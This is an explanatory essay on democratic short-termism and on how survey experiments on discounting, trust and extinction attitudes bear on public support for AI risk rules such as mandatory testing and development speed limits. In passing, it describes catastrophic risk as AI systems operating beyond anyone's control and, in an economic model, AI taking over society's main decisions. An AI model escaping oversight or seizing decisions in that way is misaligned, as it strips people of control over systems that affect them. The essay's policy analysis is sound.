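# What evidence on democratic short-termism predicts about public support for AI risk policy

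## What democratic short-termism means and how it could affect AI risk policy

Democratic short-termism is the tendency of elected governments to favour near-term results over larger later ones, whatever the cause. Political scientists have studied it mainly in pensions, climate policy, infrastructure and education, where costs come early and benefits come late. Artificial intelligence (AI) poses a similar problem. Researchers and company heads warn that advanced AI could slip out of human control, and some of them have asked lawmakers for rules that would cost money and delay products. Whether such rules pass and last depends partly on whether voters would accept expense and delay now to prevent a catastrophe that may never happen.

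Many scholars expect democracies to do badly at this sort of choice. MacKenzie (2013), in *Future Publics*, lists the usual reasons: short electoral cycles, voters' immediate concerns, powerful actors with short-term interests, and the political powerlessness of people not yet born. Yet democracies differ a great deal in how they treat the future. Jacobs (2004), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Timing*, reports that between the 1960s and the 1990s Belgium's public debt rose from 50 to 120 per cent of national product, while the United Kingdom's fell from about 75 to below 30 per cent. Public spending on education in the late 1990s ranged from 3.5 per cent of GDP in Japan to 6.5 per cent in Norway. All these countries held regular elections, so elections alone cannot explain the differences.

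### Policy investments, discounting and catastrophic AI risk

A policy investment is a policy that imposes costs now in return for benefits later. Jacobs's 2004 definition was stricter. The policy must restrict people's consumption in the short term, accumulate the resources it extracts, and dedicate them, legally or physically, to a specific future purpose. Pension funds qualify, as do rules that make logging companies replant forests. Jacobs defined the term by a policy's visible structure because its long-term effects are usually unknown when a government chooses it, and often remain disputed for decades.

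AI rules fit this strict definition poorly, since a rule that delays a product puts nothing in a fund. They fit the looser usage in Boston's *Governing for the Future* (2014), which counts regulation of private behaviour as policy investment when it reduces long-term harm. If a delay accumulates anything, it is safety work. Anthropic, a leading AI company, put off training its next model by at least six weeks in late 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the company credited the delay with helping it find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

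The discount rate is the percentage by which a benefit loses value to a person for each year it is delayed. At 3 per cent, $100 due in a year is worth about $97 now. Pure time preference is the part of this discounting that comes from delay alone, with uncertainty and wealth held equal. Someone who expects to be richer in twenty years, or who doubts that the money will arrive, may discount heavily without any pure time preference.

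Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced AI causes mass death or a lasting loss of human control, through misuse or its own actions. A terrorist group might, for example, misuse an AI system to help build a biological weapon. Loss of control means that at least one AI system operates beyond anyone's control, according to a summary by the security managers' association ASIS International. That summary draws on *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the main international survey of the evidence, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) and over 100 other experts. The report's introduction, as quoted by the blog barnoldlaw (2026), describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve rapidly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Lawmakers may therefore act too late if they wait for proof, or impose needless costs if they don't.

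AI risk policy covers the measures that would lower this risk. The main ones proposed or adopted in the United States run from mild to drastic. Transparency rules make developers disclose how they handle risk, as in two state bills described by the technology news site The Decoder, SB 53 in California and RAISE in New York. Mandatory testing would put the most powerful models through independent safety tests and let the government block or delay a dangerous release. Anthropic asked Congress for this in June 2026, according to Quartz (2026). Embedded evaluators are outside inspectors who work within a company with an employee's access. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the law should require them. Speed limits would impose a waiting period before a company could use a new model to help build its successors. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence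 Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would outlaw AI that matches or exceeds human ability across a broad range of tasks and pause advanced development until a new federal agency has rules in place.

Voters can reject one of these measures without being short-sighted. Jacobs warned in 2004 that a policy investment can end in disaster if it drains resources into an ill-conceived project. A patient person who thinks the danger is unlikely or the measure won't work has good reason to oppose it. Amodei supports most of the measures above but opposes a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Opposition to a pause is therefore weak evidence of short-termism unless a study also establishes what people believe about the danger and the pause.

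### Five explanations of short-termism

Jacobs (2016), in *Policy making for the long term in advanced democracies*, found that policy scholars had looked almost exclusively at who gains and who loses, and had paid little explicit attention to when. Jacobs proposed studying long-term policy as a struggle over both how to allocate welfare across groups and how to spread a policy's effects over time, with voters, politicians and organised interest groups as the main actors. An earlier book on pensions in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States, *Governing for the long term* (Jacobs, 2011), identified three hurdles for any policy investment: electoral risk, the difficulty of predicting long-term effects, and resistance from interest groups that would rather shift costs to someone else than pay for a distant gain. Finnegan (2019), in *Institutions, climate change, and the foundations of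 long-term policymaking*, restates these hurdles as necessary conditions. Politicians need some electoral safety, they must expect the long-term benefits to arrive, and they must be able to overcome the organised groups that would bear the cost.

Within this framework the literature contains five distinct explanations of why democracies might neglect the future, and they lead to different expectations about AI.

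Economists' standard explanation for short-termism is impatience. In the discounted-utility model, which Paul Samuelson proposed in 1937, people discount their own future welfare at a constant yearly rate. These voters want benefits early and costs late simply because they care more about the near future. If impatience governs opinion on AI, support for costly rules should fall steadily as the expected date of the danger recedes, and it should hardly matter who runs the programme. But the model has a poor empirical record. *Does Timing Matter?* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2008) cites a review of economic psychology which concluded that virtually every assumption behind the model had failed in at least some situations. For example, people tend to apply a higher yearly rate to short delays than to long ones.

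Delivery uncertainty is doubt that a promised benefit will arrive, because the policy may fail or a later government may reverse it or divert the money. More distant benefits depend on longer chains of cause and effect, so more can go wrong. Jacobs and Matthews explain that today's officeholders also have few credible ways to bind their successors, who may be tempted to spend a fund that has grown for twenty years. In their survey experiment on US pensions, distrust of government explained more of the discounting than impatience did. On this account, support for AI rules should depend on trust in the agency that enforces them and on details of design. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines one proposed framework in which a federal testing centre must evaluate each new model before release. The centre could not block a release, however,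 and if it missed a deadline the developer could go ahead anyway. The testing requirement would therefore be effective only to the extent that the centre had the staff and tools to keep up, and voters would have good reason to doubt that the scheme would prevent anything.

People may also barely think about distant outcomes. Jacobs and Matthews call this "salience", but election researchers more often use that word for how much an issue weighs in a person's vote, so "inattention" is clearer. Signs of distant danger tend to be dull and hard to interpret, and they seldom come with a disaster that draws public attention. Inattentive voters might approve of AI rules when a pollster asks, then forget them until a vivid incident causes a surge of concern. The most relevant incident so far concerned cybersecurity. The Decoder reports that Amodei cites the disruption that followed Anthropic's model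 Claude Mythos Preview as proof that transparency rules no longer suffice. But Jacobs and Matthews note that voters with little attention to spare may also ignore timing altogether and judge a policy by its symbols. Opinion on AI would then depend on feelings about technology companies, and the date of the danger would make little difference.

Politicians may act short-sightedly even where voters do not. The costs of a policy investment come before the next election and many of its benefits after the politician has left office, so an official who expects to be punished for the costs will delay it. This explanation predicts that costly AI bills will stall as elections approach and will do better with legislators in safe seats. The evidence from other fields is mixed. Ogami (2024), in *The Conditionality of Political Short‐Termism*, reviewed 57 empirical and experimental papers. In some, governments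 passed fewer climate laws in election years. In another, US House members from both parties were more likely to vote for environmental measures shortly before an election, including those who took large donations from the oil and gas industry and voted against such measures at other times. An approaching election may move politicians towards the public's view, which helps a long-term policy if the public already favours it.

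Finally, organised groups may block a policy because they would pay for it. Scholars of regulation often describe environmental protection as having diffuse benefits and concentrated costs, and AI risk policy is a more extreme case. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five companies at the frontier, and these would bear the costs of testing and delay directly, while everyone would benefit from avoiding a catastrophe. Finnegan notes that a lobby can try to steer future pension benefits towards its own members but cannot do the same with a stable climate, so the conflict over climate policy is about who pays now. The same holds for preventing an AI catastrophe. Finnegan found that high-income democracies adopted stricter climate policy where proportional elections made politicians more secure in office and where governments bargained routinely with industry, and that consumers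 in those countries carried much more of the cost relative to producers. For AI, this implies that public approval will achieve little unless the companies consent, are compensated or are politically defeated.

The companies have differing interests. Ogami reports that firms have lobbied for climate rules that would hurt their competitors more than themselves, and that some industries backed a cheap measure to prevent a more expensive one. An AI company that calls for mandatory testing could be alarmed about the risks, seeking a similar commercial advantage, or both. Commercial pressure can also weaken a measure that a company supports. Amodei recommended waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next, but Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait. The Straits Times attributed the difference to pressure from investors and competitors.

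### From opinion to lasting policy

Polls measure stated support, meaning approval that respondents can express without giving anything up. Several things must happen before that approval leads to a law that protects anyone. The issue needs salience, meaning that people consider it when they vote rather than only taking a side when asked. Enough of them must then change their votes, or look likely to. Politicians must notice this and believe that voters will reward action, or at least forgive its downsides. A majority must adopt the measure. The measure then needs policy durability, meaning that it survives changes of government and organised opposition.

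Each of the five explanations applies to particular steps. Impatience and uncertainty about delivery reduce public support. Inattention can leave support high but salience low, so that backing a popular policy doesn't help politicians win seats. Electoral incentives work through politicians' beliefs, which may be wrong. Organised opponents have most of their influence during and after adoption, when the public is no longer paying attention.

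Each of these steps needs a different kind of evidence. Researchers often measure support with a conjoint experiment, a survey in which people choose between options whose features vary at random, which isolates the effect of each feature. This method can show how much a delayed benefit or a higher tax reduces approval, but not whether anyone would change their vote because of it. Election returns provide evidence about votes, surveys of officials provide evidence about politicians' beliefs, and only the histories of actual policies show whether policies last. A strong result at one step therefore doesn't support a conclusion about the next. In Ogami's summary of a Finnish conjoint experiment, people accepted policies whose benefits came five to ten years later, beyond the next election, but support dropped significantly at 20 to 30 years. That finding gives a politician some information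 about public opinion but almost none about what would happen to a bill.

Adoption is the step at which American AI policy has most visibly stalled. When Sanders and Casar introduced their superintelligence ban in September 2026, Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought it unlikely to pass because Republicans controlled Congress and President Donald Trump was resisting calls for more oversight. After the November elections, Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, saw an appetite for AI regulation among members of the new Congress but noted that any law would have to survive a presidential veto. Londono welcomes that obstacle, writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours light regulation. Both articles explain the difficulty of passing a law by the positions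 of elected officials, not by public opinion.

Keeping a policy in place is a separate problem because, as Boston observes, even far-sighted leaders cannot bind their successors. Some policies create groups that defend them. Campbell (2012) reviewed research on how existing social policies change the public's interests and beliefs, and so shape later policy. A pension scheme, for example, creates a group of voters with an interest in keeping it. A rule that prevents an AI catastrophe creates no comparable group, because nobody can point to the harm they escaped. It might still create other defenders, such as the firms that carry out required tests, or developers that have already paid to comply and do not want cheaper rivals.

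### A worked example

A simple formula separates some of these forces. Suppose a policy would deliver a benefit B in t years. Its value today is

q × s^t × B / (1 + r)^t

where q is the chance that the policy works as promised, s is the yearly chance that it survives politically, and r is the discount rate. Since q and s already account for doubt, r must cover time alone; otherwise the calculation would count the same doubt twice. The numbers that follow are illustrative. They set r at 3 per cent and s at 0.95, meaning that a policy has a one-in-twenty chance of repeal each year.

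| Years until the benefit | Share left after time alone | Share left after survival alone | Share left after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| 40 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.04 |

Over 40 years, a one-in-twenty chance of repeal each year removes more of a policy's value than discounting at 3 per cent a year does. A voter who expects that risk and discounts at that rate makes the same choices as one who is certain the policy will survive but discounts at 8.4 per cent a year (1.03 divided by 0.95, minus one). Researchers vary trust and timing separately because someone who saw only the voter's choices could mistake distrust for impatience.

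If avoiding an AI catastrophe is worth $100,000 to a voter, a policy that lowers the chance of one by a percentage point has a benefit B of $1,000. Suppose the policy costs $200 today and the voter gives it an even chance of working, so q is 0.5. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, the policy is worth $334 if the danger is five years away, and the voter accepts it. If the danger is 40 years away, the policy is worth $20 and the voter refuses. In the five-year case, a far more impatient voter with a discount rate of 10 per cent would still accept, because the policy would be worth $240. But if the rate stays at 3 per cent and the voter's confidence in the policy falls from 0.5 to 0.25, its value drops to $167 and the voter refuses.

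This is why the time horizon matters so much for AI. Climate policy and pensions run over decades, so discounting can remove most of the benefit's value. Finnegan, following earlier work, treats lasting at least a human generation as a defining feature of long-term problems. The danger from AI may come sooner. The Straits Times reports signs that AI capable of improving itself could arrive within years, and the people at risk would include most of today's voters, which makes MacKenzie's point about the unborn much weaker. If the danger is that close, impatience would reduce support less. Doubt about delivery would remain, because the chance that a policy works (q) does not depend on how far away the benefit is (t). A test that fails to catch a dangerous model is worthless whether the model appears next year or in 2066.

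If people discount short delays most steeply, as the psychological evidence suggests, they discount a danger five years away more than the table implies. A near danger also leaves less time to act. In a June 2026 essay reported in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei complained that policy "moves very slowly" while AI advances at great speed. A law that takes four years to pass and two more to enforce would come too late for a danger five years away, even if voters supported it.

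No one knows when the danger would arrive, either. The International AI Safety Report calls the trajectory of general-purpose AI "deeply uncertain", according to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026). Suppose the voter in the example thinks five years and 40 years are equally likely. The policy is then worth about $177 to the voter, of which $167 comes from the chance that the danger is near. The voter would narrowly refuse to pay $200, but would agree if their confidence in the policy rose from 0.5 to 0.6.

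## How people value lives and money in the distant future

The worked example assumed that voters discount at 3 per cent a year. Measured rates range from almost zero to about 20 per cent. Some of that spread reflects real differences between people and between time horizons, but a good deal of it comes from how researchers ask the question.

### How researchers measure a discount rate

The quickest way to measure time preferences is to ask people how willing they are to give up something today to benefit more in the future. Bechtel, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring time preferences in large surveys*, call this the stated-preference approach. They point out that people may overstate their patience because patience sounds admirable, and that the answers mix impatience with doubt about whether the future benefit will arrive.

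People have less room to flatter themselves when they choose between sums of money. A researcher might offer $100 today or a larger sum in a year, and raise the later sum until the respondent switches. Someone who turns down $105 but takes $110 has a discount rate between 5 and 10 per cent. Some researchers pay out one of the choices, so that careless answers cost the respondent money. But money due next year is riskier than money in hand, so a high switching point can reflect caution instead of impatience.

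Economists designed convex time budgets to tell these two people apart. Instead of picking one date, respondents divide a sum between two. In the version that Bechtel and colleagues used, they make 24 such choices, each with six options: everything at the sooner date, everything at the later date, or one of four mixtures. The method assumes that a person values a payment x today and a payment y arriving k days later as

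x^α + β × δ^k × y^α

δ measures patience and is the share of its value that a payment keeps for each day of delay. β is an extra discount on anything that does not arrive today. α measures how quickly additional money loses its appeal, and economists treat it as a measure of risk aversion. A person with an α of 1 puts everything on whichever date pays best, while a person with a lower α prefers to spread the money. Researchers can therefore estimate α by changing how much the later date pays while keeping the delay fixed, and δ by changing the delay.

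Surveys about lives use the same method as the money choices. Respondents choose between programmes that save different numbers of people at different dates, and researchers estimate how many future lives respondents value as much as one life today. These choices are always hypothetical because researchers cannot carry them out.

### Lives saved now against lives saved later

Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994), in *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, surveyed about 3,000 American households by telephone in 1990 and 1991, asking people to choose between saving lives now and saving lives later. In a typical question, the government could afford only one of two programmes, which cost the same. Programme A would save 100 people from dying of pollution this year, and programme B would save 200 people from dying of pollution in 25 years. A follow-up question made B more attractive to people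 who had chosen A, and less attractive to those who had chosen B. Other respondents were asked about delays of 5, 10, 50 or 100 years.

If N lives saved in t years are worth as much to someone as one life saved today, that person's yearly discount rate is

r = N^(1/t) − 1

The median respondent treated six lives in 25 years as equal to one today. The 25th root of 6 is 1.074, so the annual discount rate is 7.4 per cent. The table applies the same calculation to each horizon. Its last column gives the rate for only the years since the previous horizon, such as years 10 to 25.

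| Years until the lives are saved | Lives equal to one today | Yearly rate over the whole period | Yearly rate since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| 10 | 3 | 11.6% | 5.5% |
| 25 | 6 | 7.4% | 4.7% |
| 50 | 11 | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| 100 | 44 | 3.9% | 2.8% |

Cropper and colleagues report slightly different medians, from 16.8 per cent at five years to 3.8 per cent at 100, because they compound continuously and the counts above are rounded. The last column is only a rough guide because the figures come from three separate polls, one national, one in Maryland and one in the Washington area.

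The discount rate falls steeply as the horizon grows. If people discounted at 18.1 per cent every year, one life today would equal about 17 million lives in a century, but the median respondent asked for 44. Most of the discounting happens in the first few years, as though people want many more lives in return for any delay and then add few for each further decade. Someone who always wants twice as many lives, however long the delay, would have an annual discount rate of 14.9 per cent at five years and 0.7 per cent at 100. Cropper and colleagues concluded that respondents do not discount lives at a constant rate. Beyond 25 years, a curve on which the rate is inversely proportional to the delay fitted better than a straight-line decline. On such a curve, moving a benefit from 50 to 100 years away reduces its value by the same share as moving it from one year to two.

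Respondents also differed widely around these medians. About 47 per cent would rather save 100 people today than 7,000 people a century from now. About one in ten preferred the future programme even when it saved fewer lives.

Cropper and colleagues asked people who always chose to save lives in the present why they did. In the Washington poll, 32 per cent said that one should live day by day, 31 per cent expected technology to save future people anyway, and 15 per cent said the future was uncertain. Only the first answer resembles pure time preference. The others are beliefs about the future, so the measured rates overstate impatience. Discount rates for money were similar. When offered a lottery prize of $10,000 now or a larger one later, the median respondent discounted at 20 per cent over five years. People who always took the cash at once also discounted lives more heavily.

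### How much the question matters

Frederick (2003), in *Measuring Intergenerational Time Preference*, gave 401 respondents several versions of the life-saving question. The estimated rate varied greatly between versions, because each one brought some considerations to mind and suppressed others. Many versions showed no preference for the current generation. A figure such as 3.9 per cent therefore reflects one version of the question, and forecasts of public opinion should not treat it as a fixed trait.

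In a later series of experiments, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2024) asked Americans to choose between saving people now and saving people in the future, varying how certain each rescue was. In one experiment, participants weighed a 50 per cent chance of saving one person now against some chance of saving one person 100 years from now. On average, they wanted a 58.4 per cent chance of saving the future person. If they were comparing expected lives, they treated about 1.17 future lives as equal to one today, which implies a discount rate of 0.16 per cent a year.

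In the next experiment the future programme saved ten people instead of one. Participants should have accepted a far smaller chance, yet on average they still wanted 51.8 per cent. The same formula gives a rate of 2.4 per cent a year, fifteen times higher than in the previous experiment. The second group probably looked at the percentages and barely counted the other nine people, since it is hard to believe that they cared so much less about the future. Both averages also leave out most of the sample, because only 154 of 489 participants in one experiment and 203 of 499 in the other had a clear switching point at every date.

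Law and colleagues found that people became more willing to help future generations as the help became more certain. Their later experiments suggest that uncertainty helps cause people's lack of concern for the future and isn't just an excuse for it. This supports the delivery-uncertainty explanation of short-termism over simple impatience.

### Patience and opinions about policy

Discount rates matter politically only if patient people hold different views from impatient ones. To test whether they do, Bechtel and colleagues first needed a cheaper way to run convex time budgets, a method of measuring patience that cost about $20 per respondent when people were paid properly. In 2018 they tested four payment schemes on 5,820 American adults and found that small hypothetical sums gave almost the same distribution of patience as real money.

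In a survey, 4,075 Americans considered a region that needs to repair its water pipes. Households could pay a constant amount for five years, or start low and pay more at the end. Impatient people should prefer the plan that postpones the cost. Respondents with above-median patience on the measure were 5 to 7 percentage points more likely to choose constant payments.

But on larger questions, patience did not predict support for cutting greenhouse gas emissions, developing technology to remove carbon from the air, reducing public debt or investing in education and skills. The stated-preference question predicted support for such policies, but it also predicted support for paid maternity leave, which Bechtel and colleagues included as a check because it involves little waiting. They suspect that some respondents give whichever answer makes them look good.

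This evidence counts against impatience as the main explanation of public opinion on long-term policy, though not decisively. The method is hard to understand. Only 40 per cent of respondents in a follow-up survey answered all four comprehension questions correctly, and the researchers had to exclude the 16 per cent who always chose an extreme option. Such errors could hide a weak relationship between patience and policy opinions. The payments also arrive within weeks, while the policies take decades. The method separates patience from a general dislike of risk, but it does not measure whether someone expects a particular government to keep its promises.

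People differ in many ways besides patience, so comparing them with one another can mislead. *Valuing the Future* (Gazmararian 2024) compared people with their earlier selves, on the theory that having a child makes adults care more about what happens in thirty or fifty years. It used a panel of 9,500 Americans interviewed in 2010, 2012 and 2014, of whom 187 became parents during the study. Support for immediate action on climate change rose by 4.3 points among the new parents, relative to similar people who did not have children. The effect began to fade two to four years after the birth.

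Parenthood also changes many other things, so Gazmararian ran two experiments to isolate the effect of thinking about children. One asked half of 2,006 adults to think about their children, or to imagine having some. The other asked parents to write about their hopes for their children. Both lengthened people's stated time horizons, by 0.17 and 0.11 standard deviations, and raised their willingness to pay for climate policy. Using a statistical analysis, Gazmararian attributed part of the increase in support to the longer horizons.

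That last step is the weakest. It assumes that nothing unmeasured affects both time horizons and climate views. No one can test this assumption, and the second experiment's result is sensitive to violations of it. Gazmararian also measured horizons with the kind of stated-preference question that predicted support for maternity leave in Bechtel and colleagues' research. To defend the measure, Gazmararian cites research in which such answers correlate with costly choices in laboratory games.

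The effect of having children may also depend on when the danger comes. Cropper and colleagues found that people with children under 18 discounted lives saved 25 or more years away at a rate 1.45 percentage points a year higher than other respondents did, perhaps because they cared most about protecting their children while they were young. At five and ten years, the two groups gave similar answers. So a campaign that reminded parents of their children might build more support for preventing a danger expected this decade than one expected in 2080, though neither study tested AI.

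### Whether people see extinction as uniquely bad

Discount rates measure a catastrophe by the number of deaths. Some philosophers argue that human extinction is much worse than its death toll because it also prevents every future generation from existing. Derek Parfit devised a thought experiment to separate the two views, and *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) adapted it for the public. It compares no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. People who count deaths will see a bigger difference between the first two outcomes, while people who care mainly about humanity's future will see a bigger difference between the last two, because only extinction makes it impossible for civilisation to recover.

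Most people judged catastrophes by the number of deaths. Among British participants who ranked the outcomes in the expected order, 23 per cent thought the final step to extinction made a bigger difference than the step before it. The figure was 19 per cent in an American replication and 37 per cent among Oxford students. A short text asking people to consider the long-term consequences raised the share to 50 per cent in Britain and 39 per cent in the United States. When participants also read that survivors would eventually build a world without war, crime or depression, the share rose to 77 and 67 per cent. Telling people that the catastrophe would leave victims infertile instead of dead also raised the share in Britain, but the increase in the United States was not statistically significant. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate death and suffering and neglect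 what comes afterwards unless prompted.

Most voters would probably see an AI disaster that killed most of humanity as nearly as bad as extinction. They would want to prevent either one mainly for the sake of people alive at the time, so their neglect of distant generations matters little for AI policy if the danger is near.

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) followed up on other parts of this work in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. About two-thirds of their American participants and 70 per cent of their Chinese participants thought extinction within a century would be bad, compared with 78 per cent of Americans in the 2019 study. The median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5 per cent among the Americans and 15 per cent among the Chinese participants. The 2026 samples were small, with 143 to 251 online participants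 for these questions.

People's answers about priorities depended on how the question was asked, as Frederick would have predicted. When asked about extinction on its own, 63 per cent of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. Another American sample ranked it sixth of eight issues, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American said the chance of extinction would have to reach 30 per cent before it deserved to be the highest priority.

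Coleman and colleagues tried to change these priorities. In one experiment, participants first considered how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. This lowered the likelihood they then required for human extinction from 20 to 9.5 per cent, but they gave extinction no more priority over other issues than the control group did. Teaching people to multiply probabilities by stakes did not change their priorities either. The worked example's formula for a policy's value assumes this kind of multiplication, so it may describe what voters' beliefs imply better than how they decide.

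### A danger 5, 20 or 100 years away

The next table shows how much of its present value a life keeps at three horizons. The Cropper and colleagues column uses their medians, with the 20-year figure estimated from the answers for 10 and 25 years. The Law and colleagues column applies the 0.16 per cent rate from their one-life experiment to shorter periods, which they did not test.

| Years until the danger | Cropper and colleagues | Constant 3% a year | Law and colleagues |
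|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.86 |

Depending on the survey, people value a life a century from now at between 2 and 86 per cent of a life today. For a life five years from now, the lowest estimate is 43 per cent, so impatience could weaken support for AI safety measures but would rarely eliminate it.

The earlier example concerned a $200 policy with an even chance of securing a benefit worth $1,000. Using the figures from Cropper and colleagues, that chance is worth $217 to the voter if the danger is five years away and $100 if it is 20 years away, so the voter narrowly accepts the policy in the first case and refuses it in the second. The true values should be somewhat higher, because those figures already include some doubt about the future and the example counts that doubt again.

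Economists reach a similar conclusion about timing. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much consumption a "benevolent social planner", an imaginary decision-maker who maximises humanity's welfare over all future time, would give up to avoid extinction by AI. In their model, AI that outperforms people at all economically valuable work takes over the main decisions in society, and the economy then grows by up to 40 per cent a year. The planner gives up a fixed share of everyone's consumption, every year for ever, in return for complete safety. With growth of 30 per cent a year, the planner would give up the following shares.

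| Planner's discount rate | To remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction | To avoid certain extinction after 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% of consumption | almost 100% |
| 3% | 87.5% | 92% |
| 5% | 81% | 27% |

Raising the discount rate from 1 to 5 per cent barely changes the payment when the danger is immediate, but cuts it by nearly three-quarters when the danger is a century away. The reason is visible in the algebra. For these two cases, the model's equations reduce to a share of

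1 − exp(−p × e^(−rT) × (ln C + gT + g/r))

where p is the chance of extinction, T the number of years until it happens, r the discount rate, g the growth rate and C consumption at the start, measured against the minimum needed to survive. Delay shrinks the stakes through the term e^(−rT). At 100 years and a discount rate of 5 per cent, that term is 0.007. When the danger is immediate, T is zero and the term equals 1, so the discount rate matters only through g/r, which captures the value of later growth.

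These results assume fairly low risk aversion. A more cautious planner would either refuse to build such AI or spend almost everything to make it safe. The results also depend heavily on assumptions that nobody can check, such as decades of 30 per cent growth.

A planner knows the odds, buys protection that is certain to work, and can make everyone pay for it, whereas a voter has to judge a bill that may fail or be repealed and has no control over whether other countries do their part. The planner also counts the full value of the future that would be lost, which most participants in the extinction studies did not do without prompting.

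The closest comparison comes from Coleman and colleagues, who asked Americans what share of global income the world should spend on reducing extinction risks. The median answer, which measures only stated support, was 11 per cent, against the 2 per cent they thought the world already spent. Their median estimate of extinction risk from all causes over the whole century was 5 per cent. If that 5 per cent risk were an immediate danger from AI, the planner would pay about 65 per cent.

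## Experiments that vary when a policy pays off

Discount rates describe how people trade lives or money across time, but voters judge whole policies, which also differ in their price, the agency in charge and their chance of failing. To isolate the effect of timing, political scientists randomly assign people to read versions of the same proposal that differ only in when the benefits arrive. If people who read the early version approve of it more, the timing is the reason.

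Some of these experiments ask people to rate a single proposal, which shows how much approval a policy loses when its benefits come later. Others are conjoint experiments, in which people choose between two proposals. These show how much less often people choose a policy because of the delay. People could choose a delayed policy 14 percentage points less often in a conjoint experiment even if most voters still approved of it.

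### A pension crisis 5 or 40 years away

Jacobs and Matthews (2012), in *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?*, surveyed Americans in February 2008 and again that summer. Each respondent read a brief explaining that without reform, Social Security, the American public pension, would run short of money, and the government would then raise taxes by $300 a year and cut benefits by the same amount. The proposed reform would make much smaller changes immediately and save the surplus. Some respondents read that the crisis was five years away, others ten or 40.

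Support was lower when the crisis was further away. In Jacobs and Matthews's 2008 working paper, which covers the first 1,067 respondents, support averaged 0.40 on an index from 0 to 1. It was 0.053 lower when the crisis was ten years away than when it was five years away, and 0.101 lower when it was 40 years away. About half of the drop came with the first five years of extra delay, much as Cropper and colleagues had found for lives. The 0.101 gap was about as large as the one associated with having a college degree. In *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier* (2013), Jacobs and Matthews reported that support was nearly 20 per cent higher at five years than at 40, which is a relative difference, not a gap of 20 points.

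The experiment may understate the effect of a long wait, because half of the respondents who read that the crisis was 40 years away still expected it within about 20 years.

A benefit of fixed size is also a worse investment when it comes later. In the main versions, the reform's real return fell from about 15 per cent a year when the crisis was five years away to about 2 per cent when it was 40 years away, so even a patient person who calculated the returns would have preferred the earlier benefit. Jacobs and Matthews therefore wrote other versions that held the return at 2.9 per cent by making later benefits larger, and the timing gap in support stayed the same. Respondents apparently reacted to the date rather than the return, so the gap cannot be converted into a discount rate.

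Jacobs and Matthews looked for the cause of the timing gap by telling some respondents that experts agreed the plan would work and that similar reforms had gone smoothly. This reassurance raised confidence in the reform by only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it did not change the gap among the first 1,067 respondents. Jacobs and Matthews report that it significantly shrank the gap in the published study, which added the summer survey.

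Jacobs and Matthews also asked respondents how much tax money people in government waste. Among those who said "a lot", willingness to pay for the reform fell by 18.4 points on a 100-point scale as the crisis moved from five to 40 years away. Among everyone else, the date made no detectable difference. Jacobs and Matthews call this second group trusting, but nearly all of them said that the government wastes "some" money. Only 19 people in the first survey chose the most favourable answer.

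Jacobs and Matthews reached this contrast by narrowing the analysis. Trust in government, measured on a standard three-question scale, made no difference to the timing gap, and answers to the waste question had no significant effect on the overall index. That effect became significant when they looked only at willingness to pay, and it grew when they also left out everyone who had read the reassurance. They had a reason for each step, since a question about paying draws attention to costs and a reassurance might stop people from thinking about failure. But they did not assign trust at random, so another trait associated with distrust could explain the pattern.

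Their tests found little evidence of impatience. For example, older people have fewer years in which to enjoy a distant benefit, but age did not change the effect of timing. However, Gazmararian's *Valuing the Future* cites a 2023 study by Bechtel and Mannino in which more patient people supported larger investments in disaster preparedness, which resembles AI safety more closely than pensions do.

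The timing gap was also significantly larger when the brief said only that the benefits were "much larger" than the costs, without giving a dollar figure. People who argue for AI safety rules can seldom give a dollar figure for the benefits.

### Changing who is in charge

In a second project, *Policy Attitudes in Institutional Context*, Jacobs and Matthews (2017) randomly assigned which institution would carry out a policy. They expected support to depend on whether the institution made the promised benefits credible.

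The project consisted of three online experiments with representative samples of American adults. In the first, all participants read a proposal to raise the petrol tax by a few cents a gallon and spend the money on decaying roads and bridges. Jacobs and Matthews (2015), in *Why citizens don’t like paying for public goods*, report that support was one-third higher when local governments or the Army Corps of Engineers would manage the repairs than when Congress would. They traced the difference to how confident people were that each institution would keep its promises. Among conservatives, support doubled when the proposal named local government instead of Congress.

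The other two experiments varied the rules for spending the money. People were more willing to pay when the tax went into a trust fund, a separate account that the government could use only for a stated purpose. This held for goods as politically different as environmental protection and border control. Giving unelected, non-partisan officials control of the budget did little to reassure people.

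This is stronger evidence than the pension study provides that confidence in delivery affects support, because each person read about a randomly chosen institution. But none of the three experiments varied when the benefits would arrive, so they do not show that distrust makes people discount the future. Naming a different institution may also change more than confidence. For example, a driver who reads that local government will manage the repairs may assume the money will go to nearby roads.

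### Finland and Japan

The timing gap in the pension study could be specific to Social Security, to the United States or to 2008. Christensen and Rapeli (2021) ran the Finnish conjoint experiment that Ogami summarised. In February 2019, about 830 Finns each chose between two policies seven times. The policies varied in seven ways, including who would decide, what they would cost and whether experts and politicians agreed. The table shows how some of these features changed the chance that people chose a policy.

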